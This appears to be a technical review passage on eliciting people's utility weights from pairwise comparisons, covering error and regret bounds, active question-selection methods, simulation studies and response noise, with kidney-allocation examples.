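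Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, reach a more encouraging result for questions the researcher doesn't choose. They assume that the answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, and prove that after n answers the standard fitting method satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖ŵ − w‖_Σ ≤ C √((d + log(1/δ))/n),

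where C is a constant that doesn't depend on n. The subscript Σ means that the formula measures the error through the questions asked. For each question, take the difference between the estimated and the true utility gap. The left-hand side is the root mean square of those differences.

Dividing by √λ converts this to the ordinary weight error, where λ (the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix Σ) measures how much the questions vary in the direction where they vary least. If the two patients in a pair never differ in their number of dependents, λ is zero and the formula places no limit on the error in that weight. With well-spread questions, the weight error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) found the same dependence in simulations, where question sets with λ above zero needed fewer answers for the same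 accuracy.

Ge and colleagues show that error-free answers may not be enough to recover a person's weights. Zhu and colleagues can recover them from noisy answers because noise of a known form carries information. Without noise, everyone picks a patient who leads on every attribute. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people sometimes pick the other patient, and how often they do so indicates the size of the utility gap, which depends on the weights.

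The estimated gaps are then accurate only if the noise has that form. Suppose a participant never misjudges a patient but presses the wrong button on 10% of questions. They will pick the leading patient 90% of the time, however large or small the gap, and a researcher who fits the Bradley–Terry model will conclude that every gap is about 2.2, the size that would produce this rate.

### Why a small weight error keeps regret small

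Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that a model with nearly the right weights can't make very costly decisions, provided the person's utility really is linear. Let every attribute run from 0 to 1, and let ε now be the total of the absolute errors in the weights. The estimated utility of any option is then within ε of its true utility, because each error in a weight is multiplied by a number no larger than 1. If a is the truly best option and b is the one the model picks,

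u(b) ≥ û(b) − ε ≥ û(a) − ε ≥ u(a) − 2ε.

The first and last steps use the error bound, and the middle step holds because the model ranks b at least as high as a. So the regret is at most 2ε.

The limit can be tightened to ε by looking at the gap between the two options directly. Since û(a) − û(b) is zero or negative, subtracting it from u(a) − u(b) can't make the result smaller, and so

u(a) − u(b) ≤ (w₁ − ŵ₁)(a₁ − b₁) + … + (w_d − ŵ_d)(a_d − b_d) ≤ ε.

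In the running example each weight is off by 0.1, so ε is 0.2 and the model never picks a patient whose true score is more than 0.2 below the other's. Flanigan and Si also show how to find the exact worst case by searching all possible attribute differences for the model's largest mistake. In this example, it occurs when one patient leads by 1 on waiting time and trails by 2/3 on life years. The model rates the two patients equally and may pick the wrong one, whose true score is 0.17 lower on a scale where the best and worst possible patients are 1 apart.

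A model can have low regret even when its weights are very wrong. If every decision includes an option that is best on every attribute, any positive weights produce zero regret. If an attribute never differs between the available options, its weight has no effect on the choice and could be anything. When there are few options, the weights can often change a lot before the best option changes.

Low regret doesn't even imply that the model usually agrees with the person, since it could be wrong about a large number of near-ties. A proof in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) makes the connection precise. Every wrong choice with a utility gap larger than t costs more than t, so

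share of wrong choices ≤ share of decisions with a gap of at most t + regret/t.

If the regret is 0.01, at most 10% of the decisions can be mistakes with a gap above 0.1. The formula gives no useful limit on mistakes with smaller gaps unless near-ties are rare.

### Rare cases and new populations

Prediction accuracy and average regret are both averages, so they can look good even when a model fails badly on an unusual kind of case. Suppose one pair in a hundred includes a patient who once donated a kidney, and the participant would always choose that patient. In a session of sixty random questions, there is a 55% chance that no such pair appears. If a researcher leaves donation out of the model but gets everything else right, the model will predict only about half of the choices that involve a former donor, because the other attributes favour that patient about half the time. It will still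 predict 99.5% of all choices correctly.

If a hospital then uses the model where 20% of pairs include one former donor, prediction accuracy falls to 90%, although neither the model nor the participant has changed. The theorem about random questions doesn't rule this out, because it covers only new questions drawn from the same distribution as the old ones. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove a result with the same limitation. If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, a model fitted to unlimited data recovers the choice probabilities, but only for pairs that the data collection can produce.

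Even when a model uses the right attributes, its worst-case loss can be far larger than its average loss. In the example above, the model with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 loses 7% of the available utility on average, but it can lose 0.375 of the full range on a single decision. Flanigan and Si's simulations also show small average losses alongside large worst-case ones.

Zhu and colleagues construct a choice among four options in which picking the option with the highest estimated utility has an expected regret of at least 0.1, however many answers are collected. The questions rarely include some of the options, so the model has little data about them and can overrate one by chance, and the rule will then pick it. Zhu and colleagues instead score each option by the lowest utility that is still plausible given the answers, which penalises options that seldom appeared. The regret then shrinks in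 proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of answers.

Developers of language models have run into the same problem with reward models, which are usually fitted to many people's choices. In the experiments in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), some reward models were accurate on a standard set of responses but inaccurate on the responses of the language model being trained. They worked poorly for training, and tended to produce responses that scored highly without being good. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that reward models' accuracy on a separate benchmark predicted the results of training much less well than their accuracy on the training prompts, and was even negatively correlated with those results.

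### Which standard a use requires

Someone who wants to rank a fixed list of options needs the order to be right, at least where the differences are large. The usual measures count every pair in the wrong order equally, however close the two options are in utility. In *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models*, Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli (2026) instead call a ranking ε-accurate if every pair in the wrong order has utilities less than ε apart. Their method estimates only how often one option beats another, not the utilities themselves. This is efficient, but the result applies only to the options on the list.

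The relevant standard for automated decisions is regret on the cases the system will face. Average regret may be enough for film recommendations, where a bad choice wastes an evening. In organ allocation, each mistake affects a particular patient, so worst-case regret matters too. Keswani and colleagues argue that such moral decisions require especially high accuracy.

Zilberstein and colleagues judged heart transplant policies by the participants' combined utility function. The current US policy achieved 66% of the utility possible with perfect hindsight, and a policy optimised for that function achieved 95%. The researchers had to calculate these figures with the fitted weights, so the missing 5% doesn't include any further loss to the participants from errors in those weights.

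They also wanted accurate weights, not only good choices among today's policies, because the set of possible policies changes with donor supply and clinical practice. A utility function with the right weights can be applied to policies nobody has thought of yet.

A claim about what people value requires a small weight error. Predicting 94% of a participant's choices doesn't establish that they care 1.5 times as much about life years as about waiting time. In the running example, the true and fitted weights lead to different choices only when an option's deficit on waiting time is between 1 and 1.5 times its lead on life years. If the study contained few questions in that range, both sets of weights would fit its data almost equally well.

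## How questions are chosen and how simulations test the method

A question can tell two sets of weights apart only if they lead to different choices, so the value of sixty answers depends heavily on which pairs the researcher shows. Keswani and colleagues describe the usual procedure as a loop:

1. Pick a pair of options.
2. Record which option the person chooses.
3. Fit the model to all the answers so far.
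4. Go back to step 1, or stop after N questions.

Random selection chooses each pair without using the earlier answers, so the researcher can print one questionnaire in advance, hand it to everyone and fit the model once at the end. Active selection uses the latest fitted model to choose each pair, so a computer has to refit the model after every answer. Two participants who disagree on the first question may see different pairs for the rest of the session.

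### Ten random questions against ten halvings

The difference can be large in the earlier case with two attributes, where every question tests whether the weight w is above some threshold. If each question halves the range of possible values of w, ten error-free answers leave an interval 1/1024 wide.

Suppose instead that a computer draws the ten thresholds at random, and that w and each threshold are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The answers show which two thresholds w lies between. Together, w and the ten thresholds make eleven random points, which divide the range into twelve gaps with an expected width of 1/12 each. The remaining interval consists of the gaps just below and just above w, so its expected width is 2/12. For N questions, the expected width is 2/(N + 2) with random thresholds, compared with 1/2^N with halving.

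| Questions | Expected interval, random | Interval, halving |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.001 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.000001 |
| 60 | 0.03 | about 10^−18 |

Sixty random questions narrow the interval about as much as five halvings, and matching ten halvings would take 2,046 random questions. Random questions are less efficient because most of their thresholds fall outside the remaining interval, where the researcher already knows the answer. On average, only about four of the first ten random questions narrow the interval, and the eleventh has a one in six chance of doing so.

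Randomly drawn patients are even less informative than randomly drawn thresholds, because one patient leads on both attributes in about half of the pairs.

### Asking about the closest call

With more attributes there is no midpoint to test, because the consistent set is a solid shape that a plane can cut in many directions. Simon Tong and Daphne Koller published a simple rule for this kind of problem in 2001, with sorting texts into categories as their application. The rule picks the case closest to the current model's decision boundary. For comparison queries, that is the pair with the smallest predicted utility gap,

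|ŵ₁Δ₁ + … + ŵ_dΔ_d|,

where ŵ stands for the fitted weights and Δ for the differences between the two options. In Keswani and colleagues' version, the computer draws 1,000 random pairs before each question, calculates this number for all of them and shows the participant the pair with the lowest.

A question with a predicted tie is useful because its plane passes close to the fitted weights. If those weights are near the middle of the consistent set, the plane cuts the set roughly in half, and either answer rules out one side. Keswani and colleagues fit the weights with a linear support vector machine, a standard method that puts the dividing plane as far as possible from the nearest answered questions. If all the differences had the same length and the answers contained no errors, the fitted weights would be the centre of the largest ball that fits inside the consistent set. This point is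 usually a reasonable middle, but it can be far off-centre in a long, thin set.

Taken literally, the rule would always choose two identical patients, because their predicted gap is zero, but comparing them gives no information. A program has to exclude such pairs or divide each gap by the length of the vector of differences between the two patients.

More seriously, the rule uses only the predicted gap and ignores how uncertain the prediction is. Suppose the researcher has learned the trade-off between life years and waiting time very precisely from earlier answers, but knows almost nothing about the effect of dependents. A pair whose differences in life years and waiting time balance out, and which doesn't differ in dependents, is as close to the boundary as possible, but the participant's answer would teach the researcher almost nothing.

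### Mutual information

Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD), which Neil Houlsby and colleagues published in 2011, takes the uncertainty into account. It starts with a probability distribution over the possible weights and updates it after every answer. For each candidate pair, it then calculates the mutual information between the answer and the weights, which is how many bits the answer would reveal about the weights on average:

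I = H(answer | answers so far) − E[H(answer | w)].

H is the entropy of a choice in which the person picks option A with probability p,

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This equals 1 bit if p is 0.5 and 0 if the answer is certain. H(answer | answers so far) measures how unpredictable the answer is now. E[H(answer | w)] measures how unpredictable it would still be to someone who knew the weights, averaged over the weights that are still possible. The formula subtracts this remainder because it comes from slips, which reveal nothing about the person's values.

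Suppose only two sets of weights are still possible, w and w′, and both are equally likely.

| Chance of picking A under w | Chance of picking A under w′ | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| 95% | 95% | 0 bits |
| 95% | 5% | 0.71 bits |

The overall chance of picking A is 50% in both the top and bottom rows, so the answer is equally unpredictable. In the top row, both candidates give A a 50% chance, so the answer can't favour either candidate. In the bottom row, the candidates imply confident but opposite choices, which is the "disagreement" in the method's name. If people never made mistakes, the subtracted term would be zero for every pair, and the best question would be the one that splits the remaining probability in half. With one weight that is equally likely to be anywhere in its range, this is the halving procedure again.

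With many attributes, the exact calculation is slow. Houlsby and colleagues approximate it by assuming that the utility gap follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

I ≈ H(Φ(μ/√(σ² + 1))) − C exp(−μ²/(2(σ² + C²)))/√(σ² + C²).

Here C = √(π ln 2/2), or about 1.04, and Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns a gap into a probability as in Thurstone's model. A pair with a predicted gap of μ = 0 and σ = 1 scores 0.28 bits, and a pair with μ = 3 and σ = 3 scores 0.45 bits. The nearest-boundary rule would choose the first pair, while BALD would choose the second, whose gap is less certain.

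In Keswani and colleagues' simulations, the computer again scores 1,000 random pairs before each question. It uses the bell-curve description only to choose the question, and the support vector machine still produces the final weights. All the selection methods use this same fitting procedure and differ only in the questions they choose, which makes the comparison between them cleaner.

### Cutting through the centre

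Keswani and colleagues use the nearest-boundary rule and BALD to select from a pool of existing pairs. A researcher who can invent the options can instead choose where to cut the consistent set and construct a pair that produces that cut. Cutting-plane methods do this by finding a central point of the set and inventing two options that would tie for a person with the weights at that point.

Zilberstein and colleagues' version cuts through the analytic centre, the point where the product of the distances to all the boundaries is largest. A computer can find this point quickly, even with many boundaries. Before the first question, it is the point where all the weights are equal. Many planes pass through the analytic centre, and the method picks one that cuts roughly across the direction in which the set seems longest, to prevent the long slivers described earlier.

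If the answers were correct, every point in the consistent set is close enough to the true weights once the greatest distance across the set is below the tolerance. The method's accuracy can therefore be checked after the questions have been asked. But nobody has proved how many questions will be needed, and Zilberstein and colleagues report that the method can stall when the tolerance is small.

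### Sorting and sieving

To get a guarantee, Zilberstein and colleagues add a second phase, which they adapted from a 2026 algorithm by Vincent Cohen-Addad and colleagues. This phase turns the search for weights into a search for the person's favourite option.

With two attributes, for example, a person's weights can be described by an angle on a quarter circle, from 0° for someone who cares only about life years to 90° for someone who cares only about waiting time. Ten invented options lie on the same quarter circle, at 0°, 10°, 20° and so on up to 90°. The utility of each option is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the option and the weights. A person whose weights are at 38° therefore likes the option at 40° best, and finding anyone's favourite option also gives their weights to within 5°.

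The algorithm samples a few options, say those at 10°, 30° and 70°, and asks the person to sort them by pairwise comparisons. They put 30° first, 10° second and 70° last. Preferring 30° to 10° means that their weights are above 20°, the midpoint, and preferring 10° to 70° means that they are below 40°. Nobody with weights in that range could prefer the options at 0°, 10°, 50°, 60°, 70°, 80° or 90° to the one at 30°, so after at most three questions only 20°, 30° and 40° are left. The person is then asked to compare 30° with 40° and prefers 40°, which also rules out 20°.

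With six attributes and a tolerance of 0.05, the list contains millions of options, and a linear program (a standard optimisation routine) works out which of them can no longer be the favourite. On average, each round of sorting removes at least half of the options that remain. The expected number of questions is at most of the order

d² log²(1/ε) log(d log(1/ε)).

Apart from the last factor, this is the square of the minimum of d log(1/ε) from the packing argument. Sieving alone takes many comparisons, since even one sort of 18 options takes 54. The hybrid algorithm first asks up to 30 cutting-plane questions and uses the answers to shorten the list before sorting. If the consistent set is already small enough, it skips the sorting. The guarantee still holds, with at most 30 additional questions.

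### How the hybrid performed in simulation

Zilberstein and colleagues tested six methods on simulated respondents with six attributes and randomly drawn weights. For each tolerance, they ran every method on the same 20 respondents, with a limit of 250 questions. One competing method was the procedure by Ge and colleagues, which halves the range of possible weights along one direction at a time. Another was minimax regret, a 2004 method by Craig Boutilier and colleagues that finds the option with the smallest worst-case loss. Minimax regret was designed for choosing from a fixed list, so Zilberstein and colleagues had to convert the tolerance for weight error into a tolerance for regret. For weights and options of length 1, a worst-case regret of ε²/2 corresponds exactly to a weight error of ε, so a tolerance of 0.05 requires a regret of 0.00125.

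With error-free answers, random selection did not reach the target within 250 questions. Sieving alone needed more than 100 at the smaller tolerances, and cutting planes alone needed up to about 50. The hybrid needed fewer questions than cutting planes, sieving or minimax regret, but about as many as Ge and colleagues' older halving method. The number of questions alone therefore gives little reason to prefer the hybrid to the halving method.

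The main argument for the hybrid is that it handles errors better. The researchers added a random number between −δ and δ to the utility gap before each answer, and raised δ in steps to 0.1. Ge and colleagues' procedure deteriorated most, and the hybrid's error was 30% smaller. This is unsurprising, because plain halving cannot recover from a mistake. If w is 0.3 and the first answer wrongly places it above 0.5, all the later thresholds are above 0.5 too, so correct answers to those questions lead to an estimate just above 0.5 and never reveal the mistake. Ge and colleagues' version for noisy answers avoids this by repeating each question, but it requires an impractical number of questions.

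Still, the hybrid was only relatively robust. At the highest noise level, its weight error was below 0.35, while the tolerance was 0.05. An error of 0.35 between weight vectors of length 1 is an angle of about 20°, slightly less than the angle between equal weights and weights of 0.7 and 0.3. By the rule for evenly spread questions, an error of that size would make about 11% of predictions wrong.

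More cutting-plane questions wouldn't necessarily help, because they would still compare options that are nearly tied. In the settings for the human study, the two options in a cutting-plane question are 0.3 apart. If the centre is within 0.05 of the true weights, the true utility gap between the options is at most 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015. With δ at 0.1, the respondent then gives the wrong answer at least 42% of the time.

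Two other methods from 2026 also have proofs of convergence. The method of Wei and colleagues makes its cuts at right angles and has an explicit maximum number of questions. For six positive weights that add up to one and an error of 0.05, their formula gives a worst case of 165 questions. In their experiments with linear utility, the method converged about as fast as the standard polyhedral method. They acknowledge that fixing the cuts in advance may reduce how much each one removes on average.

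Chen, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation*, estimate a different unknown, the shape of a person's utility function for money. Each question offers a choice between a sure amount and a gamble between the worst and best outcomes. If these outcomes have utilities of 0 and 1, and earlier answers place the utility of $500 between 0.5 and 0.9, the person's choice between $500 and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best outcome cuts that range in half. Their method always asks about the amount whose utility is most uncertain. In their tests, it reduced the set of possible functions much faster than an older method that picks the amount at random.

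### Respondents whose weights are known

All these comparisons use simulated respondents, because measuring the error in the estimated weights requires knowing the true ones. The researcher sets the true weights, hides them from the fitting procedure and then compares the estimates with them.

Simulated respondents also let researchers test several methods on the same person, because the respondent can be reset to the same weights, with no memory of earlier questions, before each method. A human who has just answered fifty random questions is tired by the time the actively chosen ones begin, and may have changed their mind because of what they saw.

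Keswani and colleagues used this approach to ask whether active selection is suitable for moral preferences. Their basic design was as follows.

| Part of the simulation | Setting |
|---|---|
| True weights | each drawn uniformly from −1 to 1 |
| Attributes | 3 to 15, with values from 1 to 10 |
| Questions | 5 to 50 |
| Selection | random, nearest boundary or BALD |
| Fitted model | linear support vector machine, applied to the differences between options |
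| Respondents | 50 for each set-up |
| Prediction accuracy | share of 1,000 new comparisons predicted correctly |
| Weight error | distance between true and fitted weights, after rescaling |

A negative weight means that the respondent counts an attribute against a patient. The fitting procedure doesn't assume which weights are negative, so a pair can be informative even when one patient has higher values on every attribute. Zilberstein and colleagues' simulated respondents never have negative weights, so their algorithm can assume the direction of every preference and only has to estimate the sizes of the weights, which is easier.

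The two measures of error probably rise and fall together in this design. If the attributes are independent and have the same range, the rule for evenly spread questions roughly applies, so an accuracy of 95% corresponds to an angle of 9° and a weight error of about 0.16. Keswani and colleagues report similar patterns for both measures.

When every assumption held in the simulations by Keswani and colleagues, both forms of active selection beat random selection in all the cases tested, as the theory predicts. In these runs, respondents had linear utility and fixed weights and made no errors, and the fitted model was linear and included every attribute they used. When the researchers broke these assumptions, the advantage of active selection often shrank or disappeared, and in some cases random selection did better.

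They conclude that a small number of queries "will almost always provide only an approximate representation" of a person's preferences. They add that earlier researchers had not appreciated some sources of inaccuracy, and that readers who ignore these could misinterpret elicitation results. The claim about approximation follows from counting transcripts and doesn't depend on the simulations. The word "almost" allows for exceptions, such as the exact ranking of a short list. The simulations support the claim about overlooked errors by showing that several plausible departures from the assumptions are enough to change which selection method works best.

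### What a simulation leaves out

A simulation includes only the errors its designer puts in. In the baseline runs, the simulated respondents and the fitted model are both linear, so the model's success doesn't show that people's preferences are linear. A failure would have been more informative, because a method that can't recover the weights of a perfectly consistent linear respondent is unlikely to recover a real person's.

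A simulated respondent who fits the model makes all the methods look good, but tends to exaggerate the benefit of active selection in particular. Random selection uses the model only to fit the answers, whereas active selection also uses it to decide what to ask. If the model is wrong, active selection still chooses the questions that would be most informative about a respondent who fits it. Keswani and colleagues cite earlier research by David Lowell and colleagues, which found that actively collected data are tied to the model that selected them and may be less useful for another model.

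Zilberstein and colleagues' noise test is also easier than it may look, because their simulated respondents can err only when the utility gap is smaller than δ, the kind of error their theory allows for. A human participant may misread a table and answer an easy question wrongly, and in a cutting-plane method one such answer can permanently exclude the true weights. The researchers also tuned their algorithm's settings in simulation, which may have given it an advantage over algorithms designed for other conditions.

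The choice of simulated people also matters. If every weight is drawn from a continuous range, no simulated respondent ever ignores an attribute completely, although real people may well do so when a table has fifteen rows. Keswani and colleagues partly address this by simulating respondents who switch to a single attribute during the session. However, they mostly break one assumption at a time and leave most combinations, such as changing preferences together with a wrong model, to future work. They also suggest comparing active selection with a fixed set of questions that were informative about earlier participants. This is a harder test than comparing it with random selection, since active selection could do better than random questions but worse than a good fixed set.

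With 50 respondents per set-up, small differences between methods may be due to chance. If prediction accuracy varies between respondents with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the average has a standard error of 0.7 points. Running every method on the same respondents reduces this problem, because differences between respondents partly cancel when the methods are compared.

Monte Carlo studies (simulations with random inputs) show that the choice of error measure can also decide which method does better. *A Monte Carlo Study of Pairwise Comparison* (Herman and Koczkodaj, 2015) simulates experts who state how many times more important one item is than another. It compares two ways of turning inconsistent ratios into weights, using a million sets of answers for each condition. The method based on geometric means had the lower overall error slightly more often, while the method based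 on eigenvectors had the smaller maximum error slightly more often.

They scored both methods by how well the weights reproduced the inconsistent answers, even though they had generated those answers from consistent ones. Szádoczki, Bozóki and colleagues (2022) did something similar in *Incomplete pairwise comparison matrices based on graphs with average degree approximately 3*, which looked for the best subset of ratio questions to ask. They compared the weights from each subset with the weights from the complete set of answers, errors included. This is a sensible test of whether a shorter questionnaire can replace a longer one, but it doesn't measure how close the weights from either are to the true weights.

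Human studies can check some of a simulation's predictions. Zilberstein and colleagues' participants needed about as many questions on average as the simulated respondents. This is useful for planning a session, but it doesn't show that the algorithm found the right weights. The algorithm stops when the set of weights consistent with the answers is small enough, and that set can shrink around the wrong weights. Keswani and colleagues call for studies in which people answer both actively chosen and random questions, and expect them to be slow and expensive. Such a study could show which method predicts new choices better, but not which one recovers the weights more accurately.

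## When answers are noisy

A participant who picks patient A on Monday and patient B on Tuesday may hold the same values on both days. Researchers model this inconsistency in two ways. Response noise leaves the person's weights fixed and adds a random error when they compare the two options. Preference noise changes the weights from one question to the next, so each answer matches the person's weights at that moment.

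Keswani and colleagues simulated both. Under response noise, the simulated respondent picks A if

u(A) − u(B) + ε > 0,

where ε is a fresh random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Under preference noise, the respondent draws new weights before every question,

w ~ N(w*, σ²I/d),

and picks the option with the higher total. In words, each of the d weights varies independently around its average value in w*, with a standard deviation of σ/√d.

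The invented participant from the kidney example prefers patient A by 1.1, because A's three extra dependents and four extra years of waiting add 1.5 and A's twenty fewer work hours subtract 0.4. A response error of −1.2 puts A behind by 0.1, so the participant picks B. Preference noise can flip the same answer by changing several weights moderately. Suppose that, for this one question, the participant's weights are 0.05 instead of 0.02 per work hour, 0.15 instead of 0.30 per dependent, and 0.10 instead of 0.15 per year of waiting. The dependents and the waiting now add 0.85, the work hours subtract 1.00, and B leads by 0.15.

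### Close calls and large trade-offs

A single answer isn't enough to tell whether response noise or preference noise flipped it, but the two affect pairs differently. Under response noise, the chance of a wrong answer depends only on the utility gap between the options. Under preference noise, the error in each attribute's weight is multiplied by the difference between the options on that attribute, so the noise grows as the options differ more.

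The table compares three pairs for the invented participant. Response noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. For preference noise, each weight has a standard deviation of one-fifth of its average, because using the same standard deviation for every weight would make little sense when the attributes are in different units.

| Pair | Utility gap | Wrong answers, response noise | Wrong answers, preference noise |
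|---|---|---|---|
| Three dependents and four years' waiting against 20 work hours | 1.1 | 1% | almost none |
| One dependent against 10 work hours | 0.1 | 42% | 8% |
| 25 life years against three dependents, six years' waiting and 30 work hours | 0.1 | 42% | 43% |

Response noise has the same effect on both close pairs. Preference noise seldom changes the answer to the second pair, because its two patients hardly differ, but it makes the answer to the third almost random.

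The Bradley–Terry model assumes that answers are noisy. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* derives the model by adding an independent error to the utility of each option. If these errors follow a Gumbel distribution (a slightly lopsided bell curve) with scale σ, the result is the usual Bradley–Terry formula with the utility gap divided by σ. If the weights also vary at random, the result is a mixed logit model.

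Active selection tends to ask about close calls, where response noise is most likely to change the answer. Boerstler and colleagues point out that researchers need answers to difficult queries to locate a person's decision boundary, but people answer those queries least consistently. Close calls can still be worth asking about because the chance of each answer changes fastest near a tie. In the third pair, the participant picks the patient with more life years 58% of the time under response noise. If their weight per life year were 0.08 instead of 0.10, they would do so only 21% of the time. Lowering the weight per dependent by 20% as well changes the corresponding probability in the second pair only from 58% to 53%. Under response noise, the best questions therefore combine a small utility gap with large differences that favor opposite patients.

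### Active selection under the two kinds of noise

Keswani and colleagues compared random selection with their two active methods at different noise levels. Under response noise, BALD predicted choices better than random selection even when σ was high. With σ at 2, it overtook random selection after about 20 questions. The nearest-boundary rule beat random selection at low noise but lost its advantage as the noise increased. A likely reason is that BALD, unlike the nearest-boundary rule, favours pairs whose utility gap is uncertain, and these pairs usually have large attribute differences.

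Both active methods did about as well as random selection at almost every level of preference noise above zero. Once σ exceeded 1, all three methods learned poorly. The weight error followed the same pattern as prediction accuracy.

The formulas suggest that BALD lost its lead because it assumes noise of a fixed size. Doubling every difference between two patients doubles the utility gap, which helps if the noise stays the same size. But preference noise doubles too, so BALD keeps choosing pairs with large differences even though they bring no benefit.

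However, the two values of σ are on different scales. The attributes in these simulations run from 1 to 10, so two random options typically differ by about 4 on each. Preference noise with σ = 1 therefore disturbs the utility gap about as much as response noise with σ = 4. For a typical respondent with five attributes and σ = 2, response noise reverses about 12% of the answers to random questions, while preference noise reverses about 32%. The difference in the amount of noise explains part of the contrast between the two results, but probably not all of it, because the active methods had no clear lead at most levels of preference noise.

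Keswani and colleagues also simulated respondents who become more consistent with practice, by dividing σ by the square root of the number of questions asked so far. A respondent who starts with σ = 10 has σ = 2 by question 25. Active selection then did much better than random selection under response noise, but under preference noise it did so only when the initial noise was fairly small.

### How often people contradict themselves

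Boerstler and colleagues measured inconsistency directly by repeating six kidney queries, three designed to have an obvious answer and three to divide participants. Their first study, with four attributes, included each of the six once per session. Their second, with five attributes, included each twice, so a participant who completed all ten sessions saw each one 20 times. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and shuffled the order of the attributes to make the repeats harder to notice. They analysed only the participants who gave at least 300 answers, which left 19 of the 30 recruits in the first study and 52 of the 82 in the second.

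A participant's stability on a query is the percentage of times they chose whichever patient they chose more often. In the second study, average stability was at least 99% on the easy queries. On the three divisive ones it was 86%, 86% and 88%, so participants departed from their majority choice 12–14% of the time. In the first study, they did so 10% of the time on the one query that clearly divided participants. The paper's abstract gives a wider range, 10–18%, which Keswani and colleagues also cite. Stability on the divisive queries ranged from 50% to 100% across participants, and only five of the 52 participants in the second study gave the same answer every time to all six queries.

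Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause of inconsistent answers. In the second study, participants took longer over answers that differed from their majority choice, with a median of 8 seconds compared with 6 for the others. They also had to confirm each choice, and went back to change it in fewer than 2% of cases, so accidental selections were probably rare. Complexity alone doesn't explain the inconsistency either, because the patients in one of the easy queries differed on all five attributes and participants' answers were still 99% stable.

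Stability on the divisive queries rose with the gap in fitted utility (correlation 0.43). Some of this correlation may be an artefact, because the researchers estimated each participant's weights from all of their answers, including those to the repeated queries, so someone who always picks patient A will get weights that favour A. Response noise would produce this pattern, but preference noise could too, since all three divisive queries involve trade-offs across five attributes. Participants may also have changed their minds during the two weeks, or picked arbitrarily because they couldn't decide.

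People also contradict themselves when they choose between gambles. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility* cites experimental evidence that people repeat the same risky choice about 75–85% of the time on average. *Error Propagation in the Elicitation of Utility and Probability Weighting Functions* (Blavatskyy, 2006) lists several experiments from 1989 to 1994 that found randomness in repeated risky choices, and notes that real payments reduced it in two studies. Researchers can't attach real stakes in the same way to choices about invented kidney patients.

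People can be much more consistent about options they know well. In *Consensus and fragmentation in academic publication preferences*, Van Buskirk, Hohmann and colleagues (2026) asked 3,510 US professors to compare venues where they would like to publish. Each professor made 46 comparisons on average. Only 3.3% of the answers contradicted the ranking fitted to the same person's answers, and 56% of the professors never contradicted theirs. This measure understates the noise, because the ranking is chosen to agree with the answers, including the mistaken ones. The contradictions mostly involved venues that the person ranked low.

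### The ceiling on prediction accuracy

Suppose a participant has a stable preference on every question, and each answer departs from it independently with probability q. Two answers to the same question disagree if exactly one of them departs, which has probability

q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).

If 18% of repeated answers disagree, q is 0.1, so even a model with exactly the right weights would match only 90% of the participant's answers on average.

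| Repeated answers that disagree | Chance that one answer departs (q) | Highest expected prediction accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.03 | 97% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 95% |
| 18% | 0.10 | 90% |
| 25% | 0.15 | 85% |
| 32% | 0.20 | 80% |

For the gambles, a consistency of 75–85% means that 15–25% of repeated answers disagree, which gives a ceiling of 85–92%.

The rate in the kidney study is the share of answers that depart from a person's majority choice. With many repeats, this share is close to q, so a rate of 14% implies a ceiling of about 86%. Treating it as the rate of disagreement between two answers would wrongly give a q of 0.08 and a ceiling of 92%. The majority measure also makes very noisy people look more stable than they are, because chance alone produces a majority. A participant who tosses a coin on each of 20 repeats will appear 59% stable on average.

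The ceiling also depends on the questions. In the second kidney study it was about 87% for the divisive queries and 99% for the easy ones, so a test with equal numbers of both would have a ceiling of about 93%. A test of actively chosen close calls will have a lower ceiling than a test of random pairs, even for the same participant and model.

A researcher who knows q can estimate how often a model matches the stable preferences behind the answers. If the model matches a share m of the answers, the estimate is

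(m − q) / (1 − 2q).

With q = 0.1, the formula corrects a measured accuracy of 84% to 92.5%. It assumes that the participant's errors are independent of the model's. In practice both tend to occur on close calls, and the corrected figure then overstates the model's accuracy.

### How quickly more answers reduce the error

*Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility* gives error bounds for a person who chooses between gambles with response noise. The unknown is the person's utility function for money. The method assumes that the person prefers more money and dislikes risk, estimates the utility of each of the N payoffs in the questions, and joins these points with straight lines. After K answers to well-spread questions, the error at the N payoffs is, with high probability, at most of the order

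√(N/K).

If the payoffs stay the same, halving this bound takes four times as many questions. Adding more payoffs gives a better picture of the utility function between the points, but leaves fewer answers to estimate each one. The bound for the whole function is of the order

1/N + √(N/K).

This is smallest when N grows in proportion to the cube root of K, and halving it then takes eight times as many questions.

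These bounds show how quickly the error falls, but they don't guarantee useful accuracy after a session of normal length. With five payoffs, 95% confidence, and a noise scale at least as large as the utility gap between the best and worst payoffs, a person would have to answer about 19,000 questions, even ideally spread ones, before the bound fell below the greatest possible error.

Poorly spread questions slow learning down or stop it. Suppose the payoffs are $0, $30,000, $60,000 and $100,000, but every question offers a choice between a sure $30,000 and a gamble on $0 or $100,000. More answers will keep improving the estimate of the utility of $30,000, but they will never determine the utility of $60,000, because only the assumptions about money and risk restrict it. In such cases the bound includes a term that doesn't shrink as K grows. If the questions cover every direction, but cover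 one only weakly, the error still shrinks but starts from a higher level.

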